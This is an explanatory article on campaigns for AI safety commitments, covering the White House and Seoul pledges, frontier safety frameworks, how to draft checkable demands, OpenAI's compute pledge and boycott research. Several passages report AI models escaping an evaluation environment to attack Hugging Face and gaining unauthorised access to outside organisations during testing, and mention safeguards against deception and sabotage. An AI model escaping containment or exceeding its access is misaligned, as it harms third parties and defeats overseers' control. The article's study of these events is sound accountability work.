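# Measurable demands in campaigns for AI developer safety commitments

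## What do campaigns ask AI developers to promise?

Campaigns for AI safety commitments try to get companies that build artificial intelligence to make public promises about how they test, release and restrict their models, and to keep those promises. They aim mostly at frontier developers, the companies whose models are among the most capable of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. A demand is what a campaign asks a company to do, stop doing or disclose. A commitment is a company's public promise about its future conduct, whether or not it is legally binding. The largest developers made two sets of voluntary commitments to governments in 2023 and 2024, and campaigns have since spent much of their effort asking whether the companies kept them and calling for more.

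### Who makes demands

Advocacy organisations have little direct hold on a company, so they work through publicity, courts and lawmakers. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), joined Public Citizen, Consumer Reports and other groups in a letter to the US Senate. They wanted the government, and not the companies, to set binding safety standards, and they wanted mandatory independent audits of AI models. (An audit is an independent examination of whether a company meets a stated standard, ending in a reported finding.)

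QuitGPT, a campaign that urges consumers to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, surged in early March 2026 after OpenAI agreed to deploy its models on classified US military networks. In *'Cancel ChatGPT'*, Farrant (2026) reported the campaign's claim that more than 1.5 million people had taken action, a figure that combines cancellations, shared posts and website sign-ups. In a later interview with Psst.org, a nonprofit that helps tech workers disclose wrongdoing, the organisers claimed four and a half million participants but estimated that they had directly caused just over 200,000 cancellations (*Raving Against the Machine*). Psst.org had not verified either number.

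Investors can file resolutions, vote on them and ask for meetings with management. In April 2026 Zevin Asset Management wrote to Alphabet, Google's parent company, after Alphabet opposed a resolution on how it oversees governments' use of its technology. The letter's signatories managed $1.15 trillion, according to CNA's *Alphabet investors push for safeguards on use of its cloud, AI tech*, but their votes depended on their Alphabet shares, which were worth only about $2.2 billion. By June they had a more powerful ally in the world's largest sovereign wealth fund, as Nolan (2026) reported in *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*.

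Employees can resign, refuse work or speak out. In July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed a petition for an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" AI development. It is an unusual example of employee pressure because the signatories include Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, according to Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*.

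Legislators can turn a request into a legal duty. California's legislature did so in 2025 with Senate Bill 53, which requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a policy on catastrophic risk. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, quotes the bill beside the companies' own policies. The bill made compulsory roughly what many of these companies had already promised.

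Strictly, neither the Senate letter nor the staff petition makes a demand of a developer, because both are addressed to the US government and no company could meet them alone. This makes them easy to endorse. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI told CNN it hoped to contribute to government-led work on pacing, which did not commit the company to anything. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder who has since left, came closer to a demand when he added to his signature that he would like the labs to start designing pacing mechanisms voluntarily, before the government steps in.

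### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight promises to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring, Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In brief, the companies promised to:

1. test their models through internal and external red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its faults, for misuse, societal harm and national security risks;
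2. share information about risks with other companies and governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft and insider threats;
4. give outsiders incentives to find and report vulnerabilities;
5. help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, for example through watermarks;
6. report publicly on what their models can do, where they fail and which uses are appropriate;
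7. prioritise research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build frontier systems that help with problems like climate change and cancer.

The promises covered less than the list suggests, because where a promise mentioned particular models, it applied only to generative models more powerful overall than the industry frontier. On a literal reading, a company that launched a model slightly weaker than the leader's did not have to report on it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, note that the White House changed the comparison for the September signatories to each company's own most advanced model, which closes much of that gap.

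Some of the promises AI companies made to the White House involve outside oversight, but AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) reported on the day of the announcement that they gave no details about who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. When Wang and colleagues tried to score the signatories, they found no mechanism for monitoring and no criteria for deciding whether a company had done enough, so they had to break the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions of their own. The average company scored 52 per cent on these questions.

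### The Seoul commitments

The second set came out of the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included most of the large American developers, as well as Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, and Zhipu AI of China. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models, by the next summit, in France. Under paragraph IV, the most demanding of the eight numbered paragraphs, a company that cannot keep risks below the thresholds it has set must, in the extreme, not develop or deploy the model at all.

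Campaigns lean heavily on paragraphs I and VIII, and both contain qualifiers that change what a company owes.

Under paragraph I, companies assess the risks of their frontier models throughout the life of the model. The commitment to assess risks before deployment (making a model available for use) is unqualified, but companies need to assess them before and during training only "as appropriate". They should also consider results from independent third-party evaluators and from governments "as appropriate". The text gives nobody else the power to decide what is appropriate, so in practice the company decides. A developer that never gave outsiders access to a model could still claim to have kept paragraph I. Its critics would have to argue that outside evaluation was appropriate, which is much harder than showing that a test is missing.

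Paragraph VIII requires a company to explain "how, if at all," governments, civil society, academics and the public take part in assessing its risks, the adequacy of its framework and its adherence to that framework. A company could comply by announcing that no outsider takes part, so a campaigner who cites the paragraph as a promise of external testing is overstating it. A company that publishes nothing on the subject has broken the commitment.

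The text defines frontier AI but not deployment, so people can disagree in good faith about whether a public preview counts as deployment. This was one of the questions in the 2025 dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Safety frameworks and system cards

METR proposed safety frameworks in 2023, and a company published the first one that September. By December 2025 METR counted twelve, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Four more companies had joined the Seoul commitments by then, bringing the total to twenty signatories. Some signatories not among the twelve had published related documents. An older METR list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes IBM's summary of its existing governance practices and Samsung's framework for AI that runs on devices.

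Most frameworks center on if-then commitments, which are promises to take a specified measure once a model reaches a specified threshold. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk if it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At the higher "Critical" threshold, safeguards must also be in place during development.

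A company's safety framework describes which dangers it takes seriously, what thresholds it sets, and what it says it will do on reaching them. In METR's comparison, all twelve companies describe safeguards for deployment, but only nine give conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Some commitments are weakened by their wording, as in xAI's framework, which outlines thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". All twelve companies also include a procedure for changing the policy, so a company can later withdraw a promise to pause. A framework doesn't show whether the company follows it. OpenAI's policy, for example, doesn't show whether OpenAI ran a given test, or whether the people who judged a risk "sufficiently" small were right.

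Readers looking for evidence about a particular model turn to its system card, the report a developer publishes on the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic use that name, while Google calls its version a model card. The sixth White House commitment describes fairly well what a system card should contain: the company's safety evaluations, significant limitations, effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. The published results can be quite specific. OpenAI has reported that versions of its deep research system without safeguards were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and Anthropic has described trials measuring how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped novices with related work.

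But the developer chooses the tests, usually runs them, and always writes the card. It may also hold back results on dangerous capabilities, since the White House text covers them only to the extent that publishing them is responsible. That exception is reasonable, because some details could help someone build a weapon, but outsiders can't see how widely a company applies it. The sixth commitment also covers only public releases, so a model that a company uses or tests internally may never get a card. That is part of what ARI and its co-signatories objected to when they accused AI companies of not being fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models.

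### Five kinds of demand

Demands on developers fall roughly into five kinds: disclosure, procedure, resources, limits on use, and restraint.

A disclosure demand is a request that a company publish something it knows. The backers of the Alphabet resolution, for example, wanted a report on how the company oversees governments' use of its cloud and AI services. Alphabet replied that its existing disclosures were enough and a further report would be "duplicative". According to CNA, one reason the investors gave for persisting was that Alphabet had removed categorical restrictions on certain weapons and surveillance applications from its AI Principles in 2025. They wanted to know what the company did in place of those restrictions.

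Campaigns that make procedural demands want a company to take a particular step before or after it acts, most often a test. Civic Shout's petition *Tell OpenAI* contains unusually detailed demands of this kind. Its organisers want independent medical experts to test whether ChatGPT refuses to give dangerous medication instructions and recognises emergencies, both before new models are released and throughout their use. They also want OpenAI to fix any failures and have the fixes independently verified. The petition is based on a lawsuit over a user's death, and no court has yet ruled on the allegations. The organisers also want OpenAI to pay for the tests and publish the results, so a single petition can contain three kinds of demand.

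Resource demands are for money, staff or computing power. In August 2026, more than 100 organisations signed an open letter on defence against AI-powered cyberattacks, in which they asked frontier developers to provide "significant funding" among other help. The signatories included OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies being asked to pay. The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* (2026) noted that the signatories suggested no amount. Without a figure, the two companies could give almost any sum and claim to have met the demand.

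Limits on use rule out particular applications of a model. QuitGPT's organisers want OpenAI to refuse to let its AI be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. Protesters outside the company's San Francisco offices on 3 March 2026 went further and asked for a public, legally binding commitment, according to Open Magazine's *‘QuitGPT’* (2026). The organisers also want OpenAI's executives to stop donating to Donald Trump and to the technology industry's political funds, a demand that has little to do with AI safety. They intend to continue the boycott until OpenAI has met both demands and someone has verified it, so OpenAI could meet the safety demand in full and still face the boycott.

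Restraint means delaying, pausing or stopping. In November 2026, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division under California's unfair competition law. They asked the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, Boston 25 News reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

Other plaintiffs have asked for conditional restraints. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* describes two cases. Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and eight other states want an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. A court could check whether OpenAI has an outside overseer, but there is no agreed test for alignment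 with human values. The eight states' order might therefore amount to an indefinite ban, or have little effect if a judge accepted OpenAI's own assurance.

### From a demand to less harm

A campaign can fail at any of three steps. The company may not make the commitment, it may make the commitment but not implement it, or it may implement it without reducing the harm that worried people.

Pre-deployment access, in which a developer lets an outside body test a model before release, was an early example of a commitment without implementation. Four major developers agreed to such testing at the Bletchley summit in Britain in November 2023. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) cites a Politico report that three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute this access by late April 2024.

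Whether keeping a promise prevents harm is harder to see, because a company can do everything it promised and the harm can still happen. In 2023 the White House wanted developers to test what their models could do in cyberattacks, and the companies agreed. The first commitment specifically includes the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities. OpenAI was running a cyber evaluation in July 2026 when two of its models escaped their confined environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site where AI developers store and share code. The Korea Times reported that Anthropic, another signatory, later discovered that its own models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. Both companies would pass a check of whether they tested for cyber risk, even though the break-ins happened during the tests. Testing may still have prevented something worse by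 showing the developers what their models could do before releasing them to the public, but the fact that the tests took place doesn't show that it did.

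## What makes a demand specific enough to check?

A demand is specific enough to check if two people who disagree about the company would look at the same evidence and reach the same verdict. "As appropriate", a phrase in the Seoul commitments, fails this test because the company decides what is appropriate. Adding a number often helps but isn't always enough. In 2023 OpenAI made a promise that included a percentage, and people still disagree about whether the company broke it.

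### OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team of researchers who would look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. At the top of *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company wrote that it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Compute is processing power, mostly time on specialised chips. Later in the announcement, OpenAI promised this compute "over the next four years" to the problem of superintelligence alignment and said it expected many teams to contribute.

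OpenAI didn't state how much compute it had secured, when in the four years it would hand over the 20 per cent, or how anyone would learn that it had done so. Readers could also easily misread what the 20 per cent was a share of. The South China Morning Post reported that OpenAI was dedicating 20 per cent of the compute "it has secured over the next four years", which omits the words "to date" and suggests a share of everything OpenAI would acquire in that time.

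The difference is large for a fast-growing company. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023. Its promise would then cover 20 units in total, or 5 a year if spread evenly over four years. If it had 1,000 units to use in the fourth year, it could keep its promise with half of one per cent of that year's compute.

By May 2024 both of the team's leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded it. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, Kahn (2024) reported that about six people familiar with the team's work said it never received anything close to 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI held in July 2023. They also said OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. They spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or shares, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. But Jan Leike, who co-led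 the team, wrote under his own name that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

One source told Kahn that the team never learned how to calculate the 20 per cent. It could have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth. If OpenAI meant the last of these, it had not broken its commitment by May 2024, because it still had more than three years to deliver.

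In a letter that summer, published by the Office of Senator Schatz (2024), five US senators asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20 per cent of "its computing resources to research on AI safety". Their wording made the promise easier to keep, because AI safety is much broader than superintelligence alignment and can include work to stop today's chatbots from giving harmful answers. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would continue to uphold its promise to dedicate 20 per cent to safety-related research over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). He also wrote that OpenAI had always intended the compute for safety work across the company rather than for one team. In 2026 Tech Brew summarised a New Yorker investigation that put the Superalignment team's share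 at about 1 to 2 per cent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

If these reports are right, OpenAI broke the promise most readers thought it had made, because it announced the team and the compute in the same sentence and then refused to give the team that compute. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it broke the literal promise, because the four years don't end until July 2027 and, on Kwon's reading, safety work by any team counts.

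OpenAI could have made its pledge checkable by adding a few details. It could have stated how many chip-hours made up the 20 per cent, promised to spend at least a sixteenth of them each quarter on a published list of projects, and had an outside accountant confirm the total every year. If the total was a trade secret, the accountant could have confirmed only the percentage.

### Nine parts of a checkable demand

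Most people would support the demand "test models properly before release", and most developers would say they already meet it. But it leaves nine things partly or wholly unspecified, and a company could use each gap to claim that it complied.

| Part | What a company could claim if the demand leaves it open |
| --- | --- |
| Who must act | A subsidiary released the model, and only the parent company made the promise. |
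| What they must do | Staff spent an afternoon trying difficult prompts, and that was a test. |
| Which models or activities it covers | This was an update to an old model, so there was no new model to test. |
| The threshold | The results were a little worrying, but not enough to need further tests. |
| The deadline | The tests began before release and will finish soon. |
| The evidence to publish | The company ran every test, but the results are confidential. |
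| Who judges | The company's own safety committee found the tests adequate. |
| The permitted exceptions | A rival was about to launch, so there was no time. |
| How long the duty lasts | The promise applied to last year's models. |

Companies' own safety frameworks have gaps of this kind. In one clause METR collected, the developer Magic commits to developing detailed tests for dangerous capabilities before it deploys frontier coding models. Magic could keep the literal promise by developing the tests and never running them. Amazon promises that when a model crosses one of its critical thresholds, "the development team will apply appropriate safeguards". It's clear who must act, but not what they must do or by when.

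Lawmakers can build questions from the same parts. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the Office of Representative Casar published an oversight letter to the company. The office asked how OpenAI had classified the models under its safety framework, at what level, on what date and by whom. It also asked which safeguards that classification required and whether they were in place before the evaluation began. These questions are hard to answer vaguely, and a later document or witness could contradict a false answer.

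### Redrafting "test models properly before release"

A campaign that wanted to close all nine gaps could ask a developer to sign something like this:

1. From 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2028, the company and every business it controls will have an outside evaluator run the tests in the annex on each new general-purpose model before the model's start date. An outside evaluator is an organisation that the company does not own and pays only for this work.
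2. The start date is the first day on which anyone outside the company, apart from the evaluator, can use the model, whether free or paid and under any label. If more than 100 employees can use the model before then, the start date is the day on which the number first passes 100.
3. A model is new if its weights differ from those of every model already tested under this agreement. The first model goes through the full set of tests. A later model needs only the automated tests, unless it scores more than five percentage points higher on one of them than the last model to go through the full set.
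4. By the start date, the company publishes the evaluator's report, with the model version, the dates of the tests and every score. The evaluator may black out details that would help someone cause harm, and marks each place where it does so. If only employees can use the model, the company may send the report to the panel in clause 6 instead.
5. If attackers are already exploiting a security flaw in a model, the company may release a fix before finishing the tests. It announces this on the same day and publishes the report within 14 days.
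6. The company and the campaign each choose one member of a panel, and those two choose a third. The panel may inspect the company's test and access records. It decides any complaint within 30 days and publishes its reasons.

The annex would name each test and its version, and specify how many attempts the model gets, which tools it may use and whether its safeguards are switched off. These details matter because a model can look harmless if testers make little effort to bring out what it can do. The numbers in the clauses are arbitrary, and a campaign could defend others. But a number is still better than "widely used" or "significantly more capable", because people can apply it without agreeing about anything else.

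Suppose the company puts a free "experimental" preview on its website on a Monday and publishes the test report four weeks later, when it starts charging. Under the original demand, the company could argue that a preview isn't a release; a similar dispute arose over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under clause 2, the start date was the Monday, so the company is in breach, whatever it called the model.

The result under the clause would be the same if the company had given the preview to only twenty trusted customers. A campaign might not want that, since small trials are a sensible way to find faults before a wide launch. The campaign could add an exception for up to 50 named testers for 30 days, but it has to do so before a dispute starts.

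Suppose the company retrains a tested model slightly to make it more polite. The weights have changed, so the model is new, but its automated scores rise by only two points and it can skip the full set. The next update also adds two points and skips the full set. A third two-point rise puts the model six points above the last fully tested one, so the company must run the full set again. If clause 3 compared each update only with the one before it, the company could keep making small improvements indefinitely without another full test.

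But a company can make a model much more dangerous without changing its weights, by giving it new tools such as the ability to run code on the internet. Clause 3 should cover this but doesn't. The clause is still checkable, because two strangers would agree that it doesn't apply.

The last case is a coding model that 3,000 of the company's engineers use and nobody else can access. A requirement to test "before release" never applies to it. Under clause 2, the company must test it before the 101st employee gets access. Outsiders can't count how many employees have access, so the panel needs the access records.

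Even this wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. One of the two models involved was unreleased, but it escaped while OpenAI was evaluating it, and a rule that requires tests can't protect against accidents during those tests. That protection requires a separate duty to contain and monitor models while the company is working on them. OpenAI itself has asked California to require monitoring of frontier models during training or evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

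### If-then commitments

A company could follow all six clauses, get terrible results, publish them and release the model anyway. If-then commitments fill this gap by tying a result to an action the company must take. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete if-then commitment as a pair of thresholds, one for a measure of risk, such as a score on a test of hacking ability, and one for a measure of how well the safeguards work. If the model reaches the risk threshold, the safeguards must reach theirs. If they can't, the company should pause development or deployment until they do.

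OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is much more specific about the capabilities that trigger a commitment than about what OpenAI must then do. Under its High biological and chemical threshold, a model's help to novices counts only if it goes beyond what tools available in 2021 could provide. Without a fixed year, OpenAI could compare each model with the one before and find that none of them added much.

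The "then" is the promise to "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deployment. If OpenAI's safeguards blocked 98 of every 100 dangerous requests, people could disagree about whether that was sufficient, since an attacker can ask a hundred times. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what the phrase means in practice, but its leaders still decide whether the safeguards are sufficient. They accept or reject a recommendation from an internal Safety Advisory Group, and a committee of the board oversees their decision.

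"Adequate safeguards" and "acceptable risk" are open in the same way. Safeguards that are adequate against an amateur may be useless against a government's hackers. Whether a risk is acceptable depends on how likely the harm is and how large. OpenAI defines the size of a severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but that definition doesn't help anyone decide whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of such a harm is acceptable. A campaign could ask for a test result instead. For example, the company may deploy the model only if ten outside experts spend two weeks trying to get around the safeguards and fail to get a usable answer to any of fifty questions on a sealed list.

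People can also disagree about whether the condition that triggers a commitment has been met. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach High for cybersecurity. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed the company had skipped safeguards that its framework required against a model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety work. OpenAI denied this. It argued that the words "in conjunction with" in its framework limited the requirement to models that also have long-range autonomy, meaning that they can work for long stretches without human help, and it believed GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't do that.

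Both readings have some support in the text. In the framework's table of risks, the words "in conjunction with" appear in the column that describes the danger. The next column lists what OpenAI must do. It requires safeguards for any "large-scale internal deployment" of a High model and doesn't mention autonomy. The Midas Project's reading is more natural, because people look for duties in the column that lists them. OpenAI's reading is still defensible, since the danger described comes partly from autonomous models.

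OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" and explained its reading in the report released with the model. By then it had an obvious interest in how the wording was interpreted. It also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests, so the condition was hard to check even under OpenAI's own reading.

After the attack on Hugging Face, people argued about whether OpenAI's models had reached Critical, a higher cybersecurity threshold in the company's framework. A model can reach it in two ways. The first is to find and build working exploits for unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended, critical systems, without human help. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company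 has*, reports that Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, thought the models had reached the threshold on a plain reading. He conceded that "of all severity levels" left room for dispute, since the flaws the models exploited may not have been of the most severe kind. That objection applies only to the first test. The second would require someone to judge whether Hugging Face was a well-defended target and whether the attack was new. OpenAI did not tell Fortune whether it considered the models Critical.

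A lot depended on the answer, because under the framework OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model. OpenAI was more cautious with a different model, Astra. In August it announced that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level and paused Astra work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, though it had not yet classified the model, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. Acting before the evidence is complete is sensible when a mistake could be severe. A campaign could turn this into a rule by making "cannot rule out" the trigger and setting a deadline for the final classification, so that a company couldn't leave a model under assessment indefinitely.

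In November OpenAI rated another model, GPT-6 Cyber, as Critical and released it to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The release did not necessarily breach OpenAI's commitment to halt, because under the 2025 wording the halt lasts only until OpenAI has "specified" safeguards and security standards that would meet a Critical standard. Taken alone, this wording lets OpenAI end the halt by writing the standards down. The framework's general rules are stricter because they require safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, but this again leaves open what counts as sufficient.

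### Escape clauses

Some frameworks also contain disclaimers that could release the company from nearly all its other commitments. Johnston noted two when companies published their frameworks around the French summit in February 2025. Meta promised to limit access to its most dangerous models and protect them from theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". Johnston objected that a company can promise anything on those terms, because it's only promising to act when that suits it. Google wrote that its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Johnston doubted that a framework with such a disclaimer could fulfil the Seoul commitments, though he still thought it useful for companies to state their intentions in public.

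OpenAI's 2025 framework has a narrower exception. The Decoder reported that the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk doesn't increase. Thresholds can also contain less obvious exceptions. Meta's thresholds depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a rival's equally dangerous model could keep Meta's own model below the threshold.

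Google's reason for its disclaimer was that some safeguards do little for society unless every developer adopts them. If anyone can download an equally capable model, there's less to gain from securing your own. This is a good argument for having an exception, but not for letting the company decide when it applies. For the exception to be checkable, the company would have to identify the rival model and the safeguard it lacks. It would also have to publish its reasons before relying on the exception, get an outside evaluator to confirm the comparison, and restore the safeguard after a fixed period unless the evaluator confirmed the comparison again.

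### When precision backfires

Precise demands can push companies towards what is easy to count. OpenAI's framework fully tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria, one of which is that OpenAI can measure it. The 2025 version tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. It dropped persuasion, and Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Difficulty of measurement may not have been the reason, since a risk must also meet the other four criteria.

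Long-range autonomy is a clearer example. OpenAI put it in a secondary group, for capabilities that either need more research before anyone can measure them rigorously or don't cause harm directly. The February 2026 dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was mainly about that capability. Five months later, models that reportedly ran on their own for days broke into another company's systems.

OpenAI's latest proposal similarly risks setting a precise limit that outsiders can't check. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, suggests that developers should have to demonstrate "sufficient safeguards" before passing successive capability thresholds. OpenAI wants to base those thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare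 between laboratories and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A perplexity limit could therefore miss some of the progress that worries people. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which relays reporting by TechCrunch, adds that OpenAI's published perplexity values come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

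An indicator is a single observable fact used to judge whether a company kept a commitment. A campaign can pair indicators so that the second covers what the first can miss. OpenAI partly does this when it proposes using perplexity alongside other evaluations. Pairing also makes it harder for a company to meet the literal terms of a promise while ignoring its purpose. If OpenAI had promised a number of chip-hours for alignment research, it could have supplied them on its oldest chips, which the Superalignment team reportedly had to use. A second indicator, such as the share of those hours on the newest chips, would reveal this. Each extra indicator takes up the company's time and gives both sides more to argue about, so a campaign should add one only if it can describe the trick that indicator would catch.

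Fixed thresholds also become outdated. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely date from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. An old threshold can be too strict if defences have improved, or too loose if attackers have found new ways to use a weaker model.

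A measurable threshold can also take too long to confirm. One of OpenAI's signs of Critical self-improvement is that a model produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. That's unusually concrete, but by the time anyone could confirm it, the dangerous period would have been under way for months. OpenAI recognises this problem and also uses an earlier sign, a superhuman research agent, which is much harder to define.

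Review dates deal with part of the problem. The parties can agree to revisit the thresholds every six months, keep the old ones in force until they publish new ones, and bar the company from applying a new threshold to a model it is already testing. This last rule matters most, because a company that has just seen a worrying result is poorly placed to judge whether its threshold is out of date. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted by METR, requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. A company whose model reaches the top tier therefore has to define a higher one.

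A stated purpose can help with cases that nobody foresaw. The redrafted testing agreement could begin by stating that its purpose is to let outsiders know what a model can do before many people use it. The panel could then treat a model with powerful new tools as a new model, even though its weights haven't changed. But this undoes some of the benefit of redrafting, since two strangers who agree about the purpose may disagree about what it requires. OpenAI accepts that interpreting shared standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment", and it's probably right. A campaign can limit this problem by letting the panel use the purpose only where the text gives no clear answer, and by ensuring that the company doesn't choose most of the panel.

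## When do boycotts win concessions?

A company can ignore even a perfectly drafted demand, so a campaign needs a way to penalize refusal, such as a boycott. Much of the statistical evidence on when boycotts work comes from Brayden King, a management professor at Northwestern University who studied American boycotts between 1990 and 2005. He concluded that companies give in mainly to protect their reputations, and that the typical boycott barely affects sales.

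### How often companies give in

In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), King studied boycotts reported in national newspapers and found that companies were more likely to concede when a boycott got a lot of media attention. Coverage had a stronger effect on companies whose reputation had already declined. According to a university summary quoted in NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*, an earlier fall in sales made no statistically significant difference, and 53 of the 144 firms (37 per cent) conceded.

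Kellogg School of Management's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011), a news item about King's next study, gives a concession rate of about 25 per cent and a total of 177 firms. The study itself, King's *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (2011), covers 133 boycotts with 189 targets, since some organisers boycotted several companies at once. King excluded 12 targets because data were missing or other news could have moved the share price, which left 177. He took the estimate that "at least a quarter" of prominent boycotts win some concession from earlier studies, including his own 2008 paper, and didn't report that a quarter of the 177 conceded. The news item presented this minimum as a finding about the new sample. A rate of 37 per cent is consistent with a minimum of a quarter.

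For both rates, King counted a company as having conceded if it publicly acknowledged the boycotters' concerns and promised to meet their demands, even if it didn't keep the promise. In the later study, the acknowledgement and promise had to come within six months. His work can therefore help a campaign judge its chances of getting a commitment, but not whether the company will honour it.

King also left out every boycott that none of his newspapers mentioned. Most of those probably failed, because a company has little reason to give in to a protest that nobody has heard of, though some may have succeeded before a journalist noticed. So 37 per cent is probably too high for boycotts in general, and a new campaign shouldn't treat it as its odds of success. King acknowledged that his findings apply only to boycotts with some national coverage. He argued that coverage might matter even more across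 all boycotts, which is plausible but doesn't correct the concession rate.

### Headlines and share prices

In the 2011 study King measured how investors reacted to a boycott. He first estimated how each company's shares normally moved with the market, using the 239 days before the event. He then compared the actual return with the expected one:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

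Here α is the share's usual daily drift and β is how strongly it follows the market. If α is zero and β is 1.2, the share should rise 1.2 per cent on a day when the market rises 1 per cent. If the share rises only 0.7 per cent, its abnormal return is −0.5 percentage points. King added up the abnormal returns for the day of the announcement and the day after.

After a boycott began, companies' shares did 0.46 per cent worse than expected on average, a loss of $46 million for a company worth $10 billion. The results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 3.6 percentage points, almost eight times the size of the average loss, so many companies' shares did better than expected.

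Street protests, celebrity support and the backing of a large organisation, all of which organisers control, made no significant difference to investors' first reaction to a boycott. Investors punished big companies more, and punished companies less if they ranked high on Fortune magazine's list of the most admired.

Organisers had much more influence over newspaper coverage. Large organisations got more than ten times as much further coverage as informal groups, and a celebrity's support multiplied further coverage by 3.9. Admired companies also lost their early advantage, because the highest-ranked firms attracted 4.4 times as much further coverage as unranked ones.

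King's model predicted that a company's share price would rise by 0.37 per cent after a new report on a boycott that had received little earlier coverage. Each earlier article lowered that prediction, by about 0.7 percentage points in his fullest models. Kellogg's news item oversimplified this result when it reported that shares fell nearly 1 per cent for each day of national coverage.

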